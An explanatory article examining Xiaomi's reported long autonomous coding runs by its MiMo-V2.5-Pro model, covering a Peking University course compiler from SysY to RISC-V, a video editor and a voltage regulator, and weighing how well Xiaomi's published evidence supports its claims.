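# MiMo-V2.5-Pro's hours-long autonomous coding and the compiler it built in 4.3 hours

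## What did Xiaomi release and claim in April 2026?

MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a text-only large language model that Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, household electronics and electric cars, released in April 2026. Xiaomi designed it for long programming jobs, in which a model writes code, runs it, receives the result and continues for hours without a person directing each step. Xiaomi reported several such jobs when it released the model, and said that in one of them the model wrote a complete compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) in 4.3 hours.

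The model has 1.02 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. It uses only 42 billion of them, about 4%, to process any one *token*, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. It can do this because it is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which most layers hold many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the model card that accompanies the files, 69 of the 70 layers have this structure, and the router in each picks 8 of 384 experts for a given token. The computation per token therefore depends mostly on the 42 billion active parameters, but the machine still has to hold all 1.02 trillion in memory.

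Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April 2026, five weeks after MiMo-V2-Pro. The two models have about the same number of parameters and can take in the same amount of text at once, so size does not explain what was new. Xiaomi credits the newer model's gains in coding to more computing power spent on post-training, the later phase of training in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools.

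Xiaomi opened a public beta of the model on its own services on about 22 April. The exact day is a little uncertain because Xiaomi's log of new models, *Model Release* (2026), gives 23 April, while two Xiaomi notices about a reset of customers' credits have cut-off times exactly one day apart, on 21 and 22 April. On 28 April Beijing time, when it was still 27 April in much of the world, Xiaomi released the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, a Hong Kong news report, dates the announcement to Tuesday the 28th.

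Xiaomi released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further training without separate permission. Anyone can legally run the model, but doing so isn't easy, since Xiaomi's example configuration spreads it over 16 processors. In the same announcement, Xiaomi wrote that the series had improved further during the beta. The company had already reported the compiler and a second long job when the beta opened, so the downloadable version may differ slightly from the one that did those jobs.

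Xiaomi released a successor to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, called MiMo-V2.6-Pro, in September 2026, as Franzen reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). On 21 October it withdrew the older model from its paid service, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026), so anyone who wants to repeat the April runs now needs the downloadable weights.

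### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a *harness* to connect it to a computer before it can repair a program. Examples include Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and Xiaomi's own MiMo Code, released in June 2026. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Xiaomi's paper *MiMo Code* describes the basic structure of a coding agent as a language model inside a runtime that calls it repeatedly. The model reasons and makes the decisions, while the runtime manages the tools, stores the state of the work and assembles the model's input for each round.

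Suppose a program contains a function that averages a list of numbers, and the function crashes when the list is empty. A user types "fix the crash" and walks away. The harness sends the model this instruction and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a *tool call*, a short structured request, in this case to read the file that contains the function. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far, and calls the model again.

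The model then makes a tool call to edit the function so that it returns an empty value when there is nothing to average, and the harness changes the file. The model makes another call to run the project's tests. One test fails, with an error message that shows the correct result for an empty list is zero. The harness passes this message back to the model, which makes a second edit and runs the tests again. Every test passes. The model's next reply is a closing message to the user with no tool call, so the harness ends the job.

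That run took five tool calls and six calls to the model. The full record of what the model read, wrote and did is called the *trajectory*, and it is the main evidence for working out afterwards what an agent did. The repaired file alone would show that the function now works, but not that the first repair was wrong or that the model got the right answer from an error message.

Tokens measure the amount of text involved, and companies bill by them. Suppose the instruction and tool descriptions take 1,000 tokens, the five tool calls and their results add 1,300, and the closing message adds 100. The trajectory is 2,400 tokens long, but the model has processed far more than that because the harness resends the whole record at every round. If the six inputs are 1,000, 1,500, 1,700, 2,000, 2,200 and 2,300 tokens long, they add up to 10,700. A long job can therefore use a very large number of tokens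 even when each step is tiny.

The record also has to fit in the model's *context window*, the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a context window of one million tokens. Xiaomi also released a base version, without the post-training, whose limit is 256,000. The invented repair job uses far fewer tokens than either limit. But it added 260 tokens per tool call, and at that rate the longest run Xiaomi reported, with 1,868 calls, would add nearly half a million. Real source files and test reports are often much longer than the ones imagined here.

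### The claims

In its main announcement, Xiaomi described three jobs of a kind it said would take human experts "days or weeks". It also made a claim about efficiency.

The compiler was a course project at Peking University. Xiaomi reports that the model wrote it from scratch in the programming language Rust, using 672 tool calls, and that the compiler passed all 233 tests in the course's hidden test suite, which is used for grading and not shown to the programmer. Xiaomi says a student typically needs several weeks to complete the project.

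For the second job, Xiaomi says the model built a working video editor of 8,192 lines of code in 11.5 hours, starting from "a few simple prompts".

In the third, the model designed a voltage regulator circuit. It worked in a loop with a circuit simulator, and Xiaomi says the design met all six technical targets after about an hour.

Xiaomi says that on ClawEval, a benchmark for agents, the model used roughly 40–60% fewer tokens per trajectory than three leading American models of the time at comparable levels of ability: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

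Xiaomi concluded more generally from its results that the model can sustain very long chains of actions, but it has given different figures for their length. It claimed "more than a thousand" tool calls in the main announcement, nearly a thousand in the notice that opened the beta, and thousands in the model card. The longest of the three runs, the video editor, took 1,868 calls, so the figures in the two announcements are fair, but the one in the model card exceeds anything Xiaomi has described in detail.

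All of these results come from Xiaomi's own tests, which other outlets reported without rerunning. The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus...*, one of the fuller press accounts, attributes the compiler result to internal tests and the token comparison to Xiaomi's team. The abstract of a 2026 talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, also mentions the compiler and the video editor. The talk was about building the MiMo-V2.5 models and drew on the developers' own experience, so its abstract adds no further support for the claims.

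### What Xiaomi published about the runs

Xiaomi released the model itself, which many companies don't do. Its account of the three jobs is much more limited, consisting of a few paragraphs of summary figures, some charts and a demonstration video of the finished editor.

| Run | What Xiaomi published | What its announcements, product page and model card lack |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Duration, number of tool calls, final score for each group of tests, score at the first compile, a short account of one setback, a chart of the pass rate over four phases | The full prompt, the name of the harness, the log, the compiler's source code, the number of attempts |
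| Video editor | Duration, number of tool calls, lines of code, one quoted instruction, a demonstration video | The remaining prompts and their timing, the name of the harness, the log, the source code, the number of attempts |
| Circuit | Approximate duration, the harness (Claude Code), the simulator, a chart of four measurements before and after | The full prompt, the log, the design files, the number of attempts |

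Xiaomi may have put some of the missing material elsewhere, such as in a code repository, but it does not appear to be in a paper. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed two papers in June 2026. One is a technical report on MiMo-V2-Flash, a smaller model from December 2025, and the other presents a method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts. Xiaomi did publish a technical report for MiMo-V2.5-Pro's successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and Franzen draws on it for details of that model's training.

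Of the missing items, the number of attempts probably matters most. The published figures are consistent with a model that passes all 233 tests every time, but also with a much weaker one that passed them all once in twenty tries. The logs matter nearly as much, because they would show what the model had in front of it at each step, whether anyone stepped in, and how much of the time was spent waiting for programs to finish. For the compiler, Xiaomi does report the score at the first compile and a later change that broke two tests before the model repaired the damage, but the company selected these moments from a record of 672 tool calls.

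The summaries also differ in places. The main announcement describes the video editor as a desktop application, but the beta notice describes a web application, and the one instruction Xiaomi quotes there is "Build a video editor web application". The accounts of the circuit differ more. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a product page with the same title as the model card, describes the job as laying out a digital chip, with improvements in area, power, timing and yield, whereas the main announcement describes an analog regulator and reports entirely different measurements. It is very unlikely that both accurately describe a single one-hour run. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that someone who had not seen the original work carelessly rewrote the description. The main announcement seems more reliable because it names the simulator and the type of regulator.

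The compiler figures are more consistent. The main announcement, the beta notice and the product page all list 4.3 hours, 672 tool calls and 233 passed tests. This makes a typo unlikely, but it isn't independent confirmation, since all three presumably draw on the same internal record.

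## What does the Peking University compiler project ask for?

The 233 tests in Xiaomi's compiler run come from a practical course at Peking University in which undergraduates write a compiler. The compiler has to translate programs in SysY, a small subset of the C programming language, into assembly code for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set. (Assembly code is a readable form of the instructions that a processor carries out.) As an intermediate step, it also has to produce Koopa IR, a language designed for the course. IR stands for *intermediate representation*, a language between the source code and the machine code that lets the programmer split one difficult translation into two easier ones.

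### One small program, stage by stage

Here is a complete SysY program:

```
int main() {
  int x = 2;
  return x + 3;
}
```

The program sets a variable to 2 and returns that variable plus 3, so it should return 5. A RISC-V processor can't run this text because the processor has no variables or expressions. It has only memory, 32 general registers (slots that hold one number each) and instructions that each do one small thing.

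The first stage is the *lexer*, which cuts the text into its smallest meaningful pieces and throws away spaces and comments. This program has 16 pieces:

```
int | main | ( | ) | { | int | x | = | 2 | ; | return | x | + | 3 | ; | }
```

Compiler writers call these pieces tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens that a language model reads.

Next, the *parser* works out how the pieces fit together, using the grammar of the language. A grammar is a list of rules, such as that a sum consists of a sum, a plus or minus sign, and a product. Because products sit below sums in the rules, the parser groups `2 + 3 * 4` as 2 plus the product of 3 and 4, as it should. The result is a *syntax tree* (the "AST", or abstract syntax tree, in Xiaomi's description of the task). Slightly simplified, the tree for the small program is:

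```
Function main, returns int
  Block
    Declare x as int
      Number 2
    Return
      Add
        Variable x
        Number 3
```

The compiler then checks things that the grammar doesn't cover, a step called *semantic analysis*. If the last line were `return y + 3`, the parser would accept it, but the program would be invalid because it never declares `y`. *Target Code Generation* (2025), a lecture from a Peking University compiler course, groups semantic analysis with the lexer and parser as the front end. An optimiser and a back end follow.

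From the checked tree, the compiler writes Koopa IR:

```
fun @main(): i32 {
%entry:
  @x = alloc i32
  store 2, @x
  %0 = load @x
  %1 = add %0, 3
  ret %1
}
```

The nesting is gone, and each line does one thing. The program reserves a place in memory for a 32-bit integer (`i32`), stores 2 there, loads it back, adds 3 and returns the result. Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust programming libraries, describes Koopa IR as strongly typed and in *static single assignment* form, which means that each name gets its value in exactly one place. An optimiser can therefore find out what `%1` is from the one line that defines it. The variable `x` can still change, because `@x` names a place in memory, not the number in it.

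The back end turns this into RISC-V assembly. A simple compiler might produce:

```
  .text
  .globl main
main:
  addi sp, sp, -16
  li   t0, 2
  sw   t0, 0(sp)
  lw   t0, 0(sp)
  li   t1, 3
  add  a0, t0, t1
  addi sp, sp, 16
  ret
```

The lines that begin with a dot are notes to the assembler, the program that converts this text into binary machine code. The first instruction reserves 16 bytes on the stack, the memory a function uses for temporary data. The register `sp` holds the stack's current position. The next two instructions put 2 into the register `t0` and store it in memory. The program then loads the number back, puts 3 into `t1`, and adds the two. It puts the sum in `a0`, the register where RISC-V programs by convention return a result. Finally, it releases the stack space and returns.

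Writing a simple back end like this is fairly mechanical. University of San Francisco's *RISC-V Assembly Code Generation* (2026), a lecture about a different teaching compiler, explains that a program can evaluate an expression by walking through its syntax tree, and a compiler can make the same walk but print instructions instead of calculating. Writing a back end that produces good code is harder. The University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Code Generation* (2024) divides the work into choosing instructions, deciding which values to keep in registers, and ordering the instructions well. Even this tiny program could be improved. RISC-V can add a small constant in one instruction, so `li t1, 3` is unnecessary, and so is storing `x` in memory and loading it back.

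### Reducing the program to "return 5"

An optimiser makes the program faster or smaller without changing its result. Here it can work in three steps on the Koopa IR. Nothing changes `x` between the store and the load, so the optimiser can replace `%0` with 2. The addition is now `add 2, 3`, and since the compiler knows both numbers it can do the sum itself and write 5. This is *constant folding*. The memory for `x` no longer serves any purpose, so the optimiser deletes the instructions that reserve and fill it, which is *dead code elimination*. What remains is:

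```
fun @main(): i32 {
%entry:
  ret 5
}
```

The assembly shrinks from eight instructions to two:

```
  li a0, 5
  ret
```

The Koopa library includes a small example optimiser that, according to Docs.rs, performs constant folding and dead code elimination. A student who wants faster code can start from it, but the techniques that matter most for long-running programs, such as keeping a loop's variables in registers, take much more work.

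### What SysY keeps from C

The fullest account of the language is *SysY 语言定义(2022 版)* (2022), the definition that a Chinese compiler-design contest uses. It defines a SysY program as a single file with exactly one `main` function, optionally with other functions, global variables and constants. SysY keeps C's `if` and `else`, `while` loops, `break`, `continue` and `return`. It also has the usual arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and arrays with any number of dimensions.

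SysY leaves out much of C, including structures, `for`, `switch`, explicit conversions between types, operators for manipulating individual bits, and pointer variables. Ding (2021) notes in *SysY Compiler*, a student's project from an earlier version of the course, that programmers have to imitate pointers with an array and an offset. The language also has no built-in input or output, so a program has to call a function from a supplied library to print anything.

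What is left still contains some traps. C's rules for filling in arrays are one of them. In SysY, as in C, a programmer can write

```
int a[3][2] = {1, 2, {3}, 5};
```

and the compiler has to work out that the rows are 1 and 2, then 3 and 0, then 5 and 0. The inner braces fill one whole row, with a zero for the missing number, and the last row gets a zero too. Names are another trap. A block of code inside a function can declare a new `x` that temporarily hides the old one, so the compiler has to keep track of which `x` each line refers to. And in a condition such as `n > 0 && f(n) > 10`, the program must not call `f` at all when `n` is zero or negative. If `f` prints something, a compiler that ignores this rule produces visibly wrong output.

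Loops need a different kind of translation, because neither Koopa IR nor RISC-V has them. The compiler has to build a loop out of labelled blocks and jumps. The SysY line `while (n > 0) n = n - 1;` might become:

```
  jump %check
%check:
  %0 = load @n
  %1 = gt %0, 0
  br %1, %body, %end
%body:
  %2 = load @n
  %3 = sub %2, 1
  store %3, @n
  jump %check
%end:
```

The `br` line jumps to `%body` if the comparison is true and to `%end` if it isn't. To handle nested loops, `break` and `continue`, the compiler has to track which labels belong to which loop.

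The 2022 contest definition includes floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), which the 2020 version didn't have. The course's version almost certainly leaves them out. The source code in Docs.rs' *koopa 0.0.10* defines only five kinds of type for Koopa IR: 32-bit integers, arrays, pointers, functions and an empty type for functions that return nothing. A compiler would have no ordinary way to express a fraction in it. The to-do list in *SysY Compiler*, a project for the course by the student anfsity, also lists floating-point support only as a "maybe". Leaving out floating-point numbers makes the project noticeably easier than compiling the 2022 contest's language, since they need their own registers, instructions and conversion rules.

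SysY is small, but people can write real programs in it. MaxXing, the teaching assistant who designed the current course, says in a description quoted on csdiy.wiki's *PKU Compiler Principles Practice* that the finished compiler can handle a program that draws the Mandelbrot set. It can also compile a Lisp interpreter that can run another Lisp interpreter.

### The course and what it supplies

Before 2022, students started largely from scratch, and according to csdiy.wiki many found this hard even at Peking University. MaxXing then designed Koopa IR and a library for it, and wrote a free online tutorial that divides the compiler into nine steps. Students first write a compiler that handles only a `main` function, then add features such as control flow, function calls and arrays. The tutorial assumes students can program but know nothing about compilers, and explains why each part works the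 way it does.

Students can write in C, C++ or Rust and organise the compiler however they like, as the course provides no skeleton. It provides a working environment as a Docker image, a package that contains an operating system's files and all the necessary software, so students don't have to install the tools themselves. RustRepo's *Compiler development environment* says the image contains the tools for building C, C++ and Rust programs, the RISC-V and LLVM tools (LLVM is a large open-source compiler project), and the Koopa software. It also has QEMU, an emulator that lets an ordinary computer run RISC-V programs, and scripts for running tests.

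| Part of the compiler | What the course supplies or recommends | What students write |
|---|---|---|
| Lexer and parser | Tools that generate them from rules | The rules for SysY |
| Syntax tree | The tutorial's explanation | The data structures and the code that builds them |
| Semantic analysis | The tutorial's explanation | All of it |
| Koopa IR | A library that reads, builds, changes and prints it | The translation from the syntax tree |
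| RISC-V assembly | An assembler, a linker and an emulator | The translation from Koopa IR |
| Optimisation | A small example optimiser | Whatever improvements they choose |

A compiler that uses the Koopa library doesn't need to store the intermediate program as text and then parse that text again, but students still have to decide what assembly to print. *Koopa IR 笔记*, a student's notes on the second step of the tutorial, describes how a Rust program can go through the library's data structures one function, block and instruction at a time and print the matching assembly for each.

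Xiaomi doesn't say whether its model used the Koopa library or a parser generator, and without the full prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the model had the tutorial. The library and the nine steps would settle many of the design decisions that a model with only a one-paragraph description would have to make itself. Either way, the work could reasonably count as writing the compiler from scratch in the course's sense, since students have all these materials. The course has also published *Kira (Rust version)* (MaxXing, 2022), an example compiler in Rust that translates SysY into both Koopa IR and RISC-V.

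### How the tests work

The course's tests check only the compiler's output, so an untidy compiler can score as well as an elegant one. Judging by the tools in the Docker image, a script for a RISC-V test gives the compiler a SysY program, turns the resulting assembly into an executable, runs it in the emulator, and compares the result with the expected one. The eight-instruction and two-instruction versions of the small program above both return 5, so both would pass an ordinary test.

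Xiaomi's three groups of tests correspond to three ways of running the compiler. In Anfsity's compiler, for example, the `-koopa` option outputs Koopa IR, `-riscv` outputs RISC-V assembly, and `-perf` turns on optimisation.

| Group | Tests | What the compiler has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Koopa IR | 110 | Correct intermediate code |
| RISC-V | 103 | Correct assembly code |
| Performance | 20 | Assembly code that is correct and, in some sense, fast |

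The Koopa IR tests mainly exercise the front end and the translation from the syntax tree. If the compiler mishandles a hidden variable or an array's starting values, the error will already appear in the intermediate code. The RISC-V tests also exercise the back end, where different mistakes are possible. For instance, RISC-V's basic instructions are all 32 bits long, according to *Lab1 实用汇编程序* (2024), a laboratory guide from the Chinese university USTC. That leaves only 12 bits for a constant in an `addi` or `lw` instruction, enough for −2,048 to 2,047. A function with a local array of 1,000 integers needs 4,000 bytes of stack space, so the assembler will reject `addi sp, sp, -4000`. The compiler has to put the large number in a register first. A function with nine arguments causes a similar problem, because the calling convention passes only the first eight in registers.

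Xiaomi calls one set of tests "lv9/riscv" in its account of the run, so the suite seems to sort tests by tutorial level as well as by output. This could explain why there are seven fewer RISC-V tests than Koopa IR tests, since students first produce assembly at level 2 and the level 1 programs may need only a Koopa IR test. If the two groups otherwise use the same programs, the 233 tests cover only about 130 different SysY programs. Xiaomi hasn't published the list of tests, so this is a guess.

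In 2021, at least, students could see some of the tests in advance through a public collection that Ding linked to. The other tests on the grading machine were hidden.

The performance tests are the least clear part of the score. A performance test normally runs a calculation-heavy program, checks the answer, and measures the running time. Scoring it as a pass or a fail requires a time limit, which could be a generous one meant only to stop endless loops or could be set by the speed of a good reference compiler. Xiaomi reports 20 passes out of 20 but gives neither the limit nor the running times. If the limit was generous, a compiler with no optimisation might have passed, and the 20 tests would add little to the RISC-V results. The other 213 of the 233 tests check only correctness.

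### The distance to a production compiler

For the four-line program above, a good student's compiler and GCC (a free compiler used to build much of the world's software) can produce the same two instructions. They differ on larger programs and other languages. GCC and LLVM each have millions of lines of code, written by many people over decades, and support several source languages and many kinds of processor. *PKU Compiler Course*, uednd's student compiler for the Peking University project, has 11 source files.

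The type systems give a rough idea of the difference in scope. Koopa IR has five kinds of type. LLVM's intermediate representation has 19, seven of them floating-point formats, according to *Enum TypeKind*, a page in the documentation of the Rust compiler, which uses LLVM.

People also judge production compilers on harder programs. Li, Liao and Qiu (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Compiler Performance for RISC-V on SPEC CPU 2017*, compared GCC and LLVM using a standard industry collection of demanding programs. They looked at the size of the compiled code and the number of instructions the processor executes when running it, including repeats in loops. Even these mature compilers can differ widely. On one program in the collection, a Sudoku solver with about 1,600 lines of Fortran, LLVM's version executed roughly twice as many instructions as GCC's, according to slides from LLVM (2025),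 and the gap was similar on two other families of processor. Both versions were presumably correct, so a test that checked only the answer would have missed the difference.

A production compiler also has to help when the programmer makes a mistake, which happens often. It should find the error, point to the right line, explain the problem, and then look for other errors. Some student projects require part of this. In the contest that MoonBit (2025) describes, compilers must identify and locate errors as well as translate correct programs. The Peking University tests check the compiler's output, so a compiler could pass them all and still give no help to a programmer who left out a semicolon.

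## What happened during the three runs?

### The compiler

MiMo-V2.5-Pro began with a rough version of the whole compiler, from the lexer to the RISC-V back end, and then got one part right at a time. According to Xiaomi, it completed the 110 Koopa IR tests first, then the 103 RISC-V tests, and finally the 20 performance tests.

This order makes sense because the back end takes Koopa IR as its input. If the compiler translates a nested loop into the wrong Koopa IR, the assembly will be wrong too, and a programmer who starts with the assembly may spend a long time looking in the wrong place. The course's tutorial follows a slightly different order. It adds one feature at a time, so students switch between Koopa IR and assembly at nearly every level.

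The first time the model compiled its Rust code, the resulting program passed 137 of the 233 tests (59%). Xiaomi doesn't say how many of these came from each of the three groups, but at most 110 could have been Koopa IR tests. At least 27 therefore required correct assembly, so the rough back end already worked for some of the tests.

Xiaomi takes the 59% as a sign that the model had designed the compiler correctly before running any tests. That is partly fair, since a compiler whose stages didn't work together would have failed nearly every test that needed assembly. But the suite seems to contain tests for each level of the tutorial, so a compiler that handled variables, conditions and loops but not arrays could still pass many of them. Xiaomi also doesn't report how much work came before the first compile, and a score of 59% would be much more remarkable after 20 tool calls than after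 300.

Xiaomi says that at turn 512 the model refactored (reorganised) some of its code and broke two RISC-V tests from level 9, the tutorial's level on arrays, then found the cause, fixed it and carried on. If each turn included at least one tool call, at most about 160 of the 672 calls remained. The model was probably working on performance by then, because the RISC-V tests came before that stage and people often refactor a compiler to make its output faster.

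Xiaomi doesn't explain the bug, but a mistake in how the code handles arrays could break two tests without affecting the rest. For example, the array `a[3][2]` has three rows of two numbers. To reach `a[2][1]`, the program has to skip two full rows and one more number, a total of five numbers or 20 bytes. If the reorganised code confused the number of rows with the length of a row, it would skip seven numbers, or 28 bytes, and land beyond the end of the 24-byte array. Tests with one-dimensional or square arrays would still pass, but a test with an oblong array would fail.

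To repair a mistake like this, the model must have received test results of some kind during the run. Xiaomi gives the early and final scores out of the same 233 tests. The model may have been able to run the full suite but received only pass/fail results, or it may also have had access to the test programs. It may instead have had a separate set of practice tests, with Xiaomi scoring saved copies of the compiler afterwards. Xiaomi's account fits all three possibilities, but what the perfect score proves depends on which one is true.

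The run lasted 4.3 hours and included 672 calls, an average of about 23 seconds per call. That includes the time the model took to write its request and the time the computer took to carry it out. The calls must have varied in length, because opening a file takes a moment, while a full test run has to compile, assemble and execute more than 200 programs, some of them slow by design. If 50 calls were test runs of two minutes each, the other 622 would have averaged about 15 seconds.

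Xiaomi compares the model's 4.3 hours with the several weeks a student needs, but those weeks include sleep and other courses. The course guide csdiy.wiki lists the course at 60 hours, about 14 times as long as the model's run. This is closer to a comparison of working time, though still a rough one, since the 60 hours presumably include learning what a compiler is.

### The video editor

The second run produced a much less clearly defined product. Xiaomi says the model started from "just a few simple prompts" and delivered an editor with these features:

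- a timeline with several tracks, on which the user arranges video and sound
- trimming, to shorten a clip
- cross-fades, in which one clip fades out while the next fades in
- audio mixing, to combine several sounds
- export of the finished video.

Each of these features is standard, and much of the difficulty is in making them work together. If a user cuts two seconds from the first clip, the editor has to either move everything after it or leave a gap. During a cross-fade it has to play two clips at once. The exported video has to match the preview, with the sound in sync with the picture.

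The model made 1,868 tool calls in 11.5 hours, or one every 22 seconds, almost the same pace as in the compiler run. The finished program has 8,192 lines, which is only 4.4 lines per call. A model can easily write a file of 200 lines in one call, and at that rate 41 calls would have been enough to write the whole program once. The model must have spent nearly all of the others on something else, such as reading its own code, running it, and rewriting parts that didn't work. That could mean careful checking or hundreds of failed repairs, and only the log would show which. (8,192 is also exactly 2 to the power of 13, a number that programmers know better as a size limit than as the length of a program. It is probably a coincidence.)

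Xiaomi reports no test suite or other standard that the editor had to meet. It calls the editor "working" and shows a demonstration, but a demonstration can only show that certain features worked on certain clips. It doesn't show whether the editor can handle an hour of footage or an unusual file format, or whether it loses the user's work when the browser closes. Xiaomi's caption also mentions an artificial voice-over from MiMo-V2-TTS, Xiaomi's speech model, which could be a feature of the editor or narration added to the video by Xiaomi.

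It also isn't clear how the model checked its work, because Xiaomi doesn't say which methods it used. MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes in only text, so it couldn't look at the editor it was building. It could have read error messages, or written a script that clicked a button in a browser and reported a clip's new position as a number. Another model could have described screenshots to it. But checks in text can easily miss faults that are obvious to a person, such as a button hidden behind a panel or a cross-fade that flickers.

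It's also unclear from the number of prompts how independently the model worked. It could have run alone for the whole 11.5 hours if someone typed all the instructions at the start. But if someone typed the second instruction after looking at a half-finished editor, that person was directing the work at least a little, and was giving the model visual feedback it couldn't get by itself.

### The voltage regulator

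In the third run, the model designed a low-dropout regulator, a small circuit that supplies other parts of a chip with a steady voltage. Without one, the voltage would vary with the battery or power supply and with the chip's activity. UNIST, a South Korean university, gives the example of starting a game on a phone, which suddenly increases the current the chip needs. "Low dropout" means the regulator still works when the incoming voltage is only slightly higher than the voltage it has to deliver.

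Vijayalakshmi and Likhitha describe the main parts of the usual design in *A High-Efficiency Low Dropout Regulator in 180 nm CMOS*. A large transistor between the supply and the output controls how much current flows. Two or more resistors pass a fixed fraction of the output voltage to an amplifier, which compares it with a reference voltage. Suppose the output should be 1.2 volts but falls to 1.15 because the chip has started drawing more current. The amplifier detects the difference and makes the transistor let more current through until the output returns to 1.2 volts.

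Xiaomi asked for a version based on a *flipped voltage follower*, a compact transistor circuit with a short feedback loop that can correct the output quickly. *A Fast-Transient LDO with Enhanced Level-Shifted FVF and Dynamic Compensation* (2026) also uses one for speed, in a regulator for X-ray detector electronics. The model had to design its regulator for a 180-nanometre manufacturing process from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. This process is old, but analog circuits gain much less from smaller transistors than digital ones do.

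The design had to meet targets for six measurements at once:

| Measurement | What it describes | What is better |
|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | How far the feedback loop is from oscillating | Higher, up to a point |
| Line regulation | How much the output voltage shifts when the supply voltage changes | Lower |
| Load regulation | How much the output voltage shifts when the chip draws more or less current | Lower |
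| Quiescent current | How much current the regulator itself uses | Lower |
| Power-supply rejection ratio (PSRR) | How well the regulator keeps ripples in the supply out of the output | Higher |
| Transient response | How far the output jumps after a sudden change in demand, and how long it takes to settle | Smaller and faster |

This is hard because improving one measurement often makes another worse. A larger power transistor can deliver more current, but the amplifier needs longer to open and close it. More current in the amplifier makes it faster but raises the quiescent current. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Wide-Input 0.25-μm BCD LDO...*, write that combining a high PSRR with a fast transient response over a wide range of input voltages is difficult with conventional designs.

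Xiaomi connected the model to ngspice, a free circuit simulator, with Claude Code as the harness. Ngspice takes a circuit as a text file that lists each component, its connections and its size, so a text-only model can do this job. The model could double the width of the power transistor by changing one number, run the simulation again, and read the new voltages and currents. It made adjustments like this for about an hour, also tuning the parts that keep the feedback loop stable and the fixed voltages that set the transistors' operating conditions. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of tool calls, but at the pace of the other two runs it would have been about 160.

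The final design met all six targets, and Xiaomi says that four of the measurements were about ten times better than in the model's first attempt. The tenfold improvement is much weaker evidence of the model's ability than meeting the targets, because it could simply mean that the first attempt was bad. Suppose the target for quiescent current is 50 microamperes. A model that goes from 400 microamperes in its first draft to 40 in its final design has improved tenfold. A model that goes from 60 to 40 has improved by only a third, even though its final regulator is just as good and its first draft was much better.

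The six targets are a better standard because they don't depend on where the model started, but Xiaomi's account doesn't include their values. If they were loose, a slightly adjusted textbook design might have met them. A comparison with a conventional optimisation program, given the same simulator and the same hour, would also help. Engineers have used such programs to choose transistor sizes for decades, and one could optimise for the six measurements. The model may have done more than such a program does, since Xiaomi says it designed the regulator from scratch, but without the prompt there is no way to tell how much of the circuit it was given.

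Xiaomi says a human designer would typically need several days, but that comparison depends on what the job included. A designer preparing a regulator for manufacture would normally also simulate it at high and low temperatures and with slightly faulty transistors. The designer would then draw the *layout*, the physical shapes on the chip, which adds unwanted resistance and capacitance and can spoil a design that worked in the first simulations. Xiaomi's main account doesn't mention these extra simulations or a layout.

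### The feedback in each run

The three runs differ most in how the model could find out whether its work was any good.

| Run | Duration | Tool calls | Average time per call | Reported feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 4.3 hours | 672 | 23 seconds | Tests that pass or fail |
| Video editor | 11.5 hours | 1,868 | 22 seconds | None |
| Regulator | About 1 hour | Not reported | Unknown | Measurements from a simulator |

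The compiler's tests check for exact results, such as whether a program returns 5. When a change breaks something, the list of failed tests gives a good idea of where to look. This is how the model could recover from a mistake it made after more than 500 turns. Without the tests, the two broken array programs might well have stayed broken.

The simulator's numbers can be even more useful during the work, because a failed test usually doesn't show how close the program came to passing. If the phase margin rises from 30 to 40 degrees and the target is 60, the change shows that the last edit helped and roughly how much improvement is still needed. But a simulation is only as good as its description of the transistors and the circuit's operating conditions.

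The model may have written its own tests for the editor, but then it was also deciding what counted as correct. The compiler was finished when it passed 233 tests, and the regulator when it met six targets, so those durations show how long the model took to reach a fixed goal. Xiaomi has described no such goal for the editor, so its 11.5 hours show only how long the model worked before it, or someone at Xiaomi, decided to stop. The editor run was the longest of the three and has the least evidence that its result was good.

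### How the story changed

Xiaomi has described these runs several times, and some of the details have changed. It has called the editor both a web application and a desktop application, but both descriptions may be accurate, since developers often package web applications to run on the desktop.

The changes on the later product page are harder to explain, and nearly all of them make the model look better. When Xiaomi announced the beta, it correctly described the students who needed weeks for this course's compiler as undergraduates, but on the product page it called them graduate students. It also added effects and subtitle generation to the editor's features and said the editor run had "zero human intervention". That phrase doesn't appear in the earlier accounts and is slightly at odds with "a few simple prompts".

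The description of the regulator changed the most, and the product page now calls it a digital chip. Ngspice can't do most of the work of designing one. OpenFASoC's *Digital LDO Generator*, a free tool that automatically produces digital regulators, uses one program to turn a description of the circuit into logic gates, another to place and connect them, and a third to check the layout. It uses ngspice only for simulation. Digital regulators do exist, but a flipped voltage follower is an analog circuit. The product page still lists four measurements that improved by an order of magnitude, so whoever rewrote the description seems to have changed the names and kept the numbers.

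The most consequential change is in the abstract of Xiaomi's July 2026 ICML talk, *From Thinking to Doing*, where Zhang wrote that the compiler and the video editor both passed all tests "on first submission". If this refers to the first version of the compiler that the model could run, it's wrong, because that version failed 96 of the 233 tests according to Xiaomi's earlier account.

"Submission" can have a narrower meaning, though. ACM Class Wiki's *Compiler 2016* gives the rules of a compiler course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Students marked one version of their code for grading, and the grading machine then downloaded, built and tested it. They could compile and test as often as they liked before that. A student whose compiler failed 96 tests in the afternoon and none in the evening could therefore truthfully claim to have passed on the first submission, if they marked only the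 evening version.

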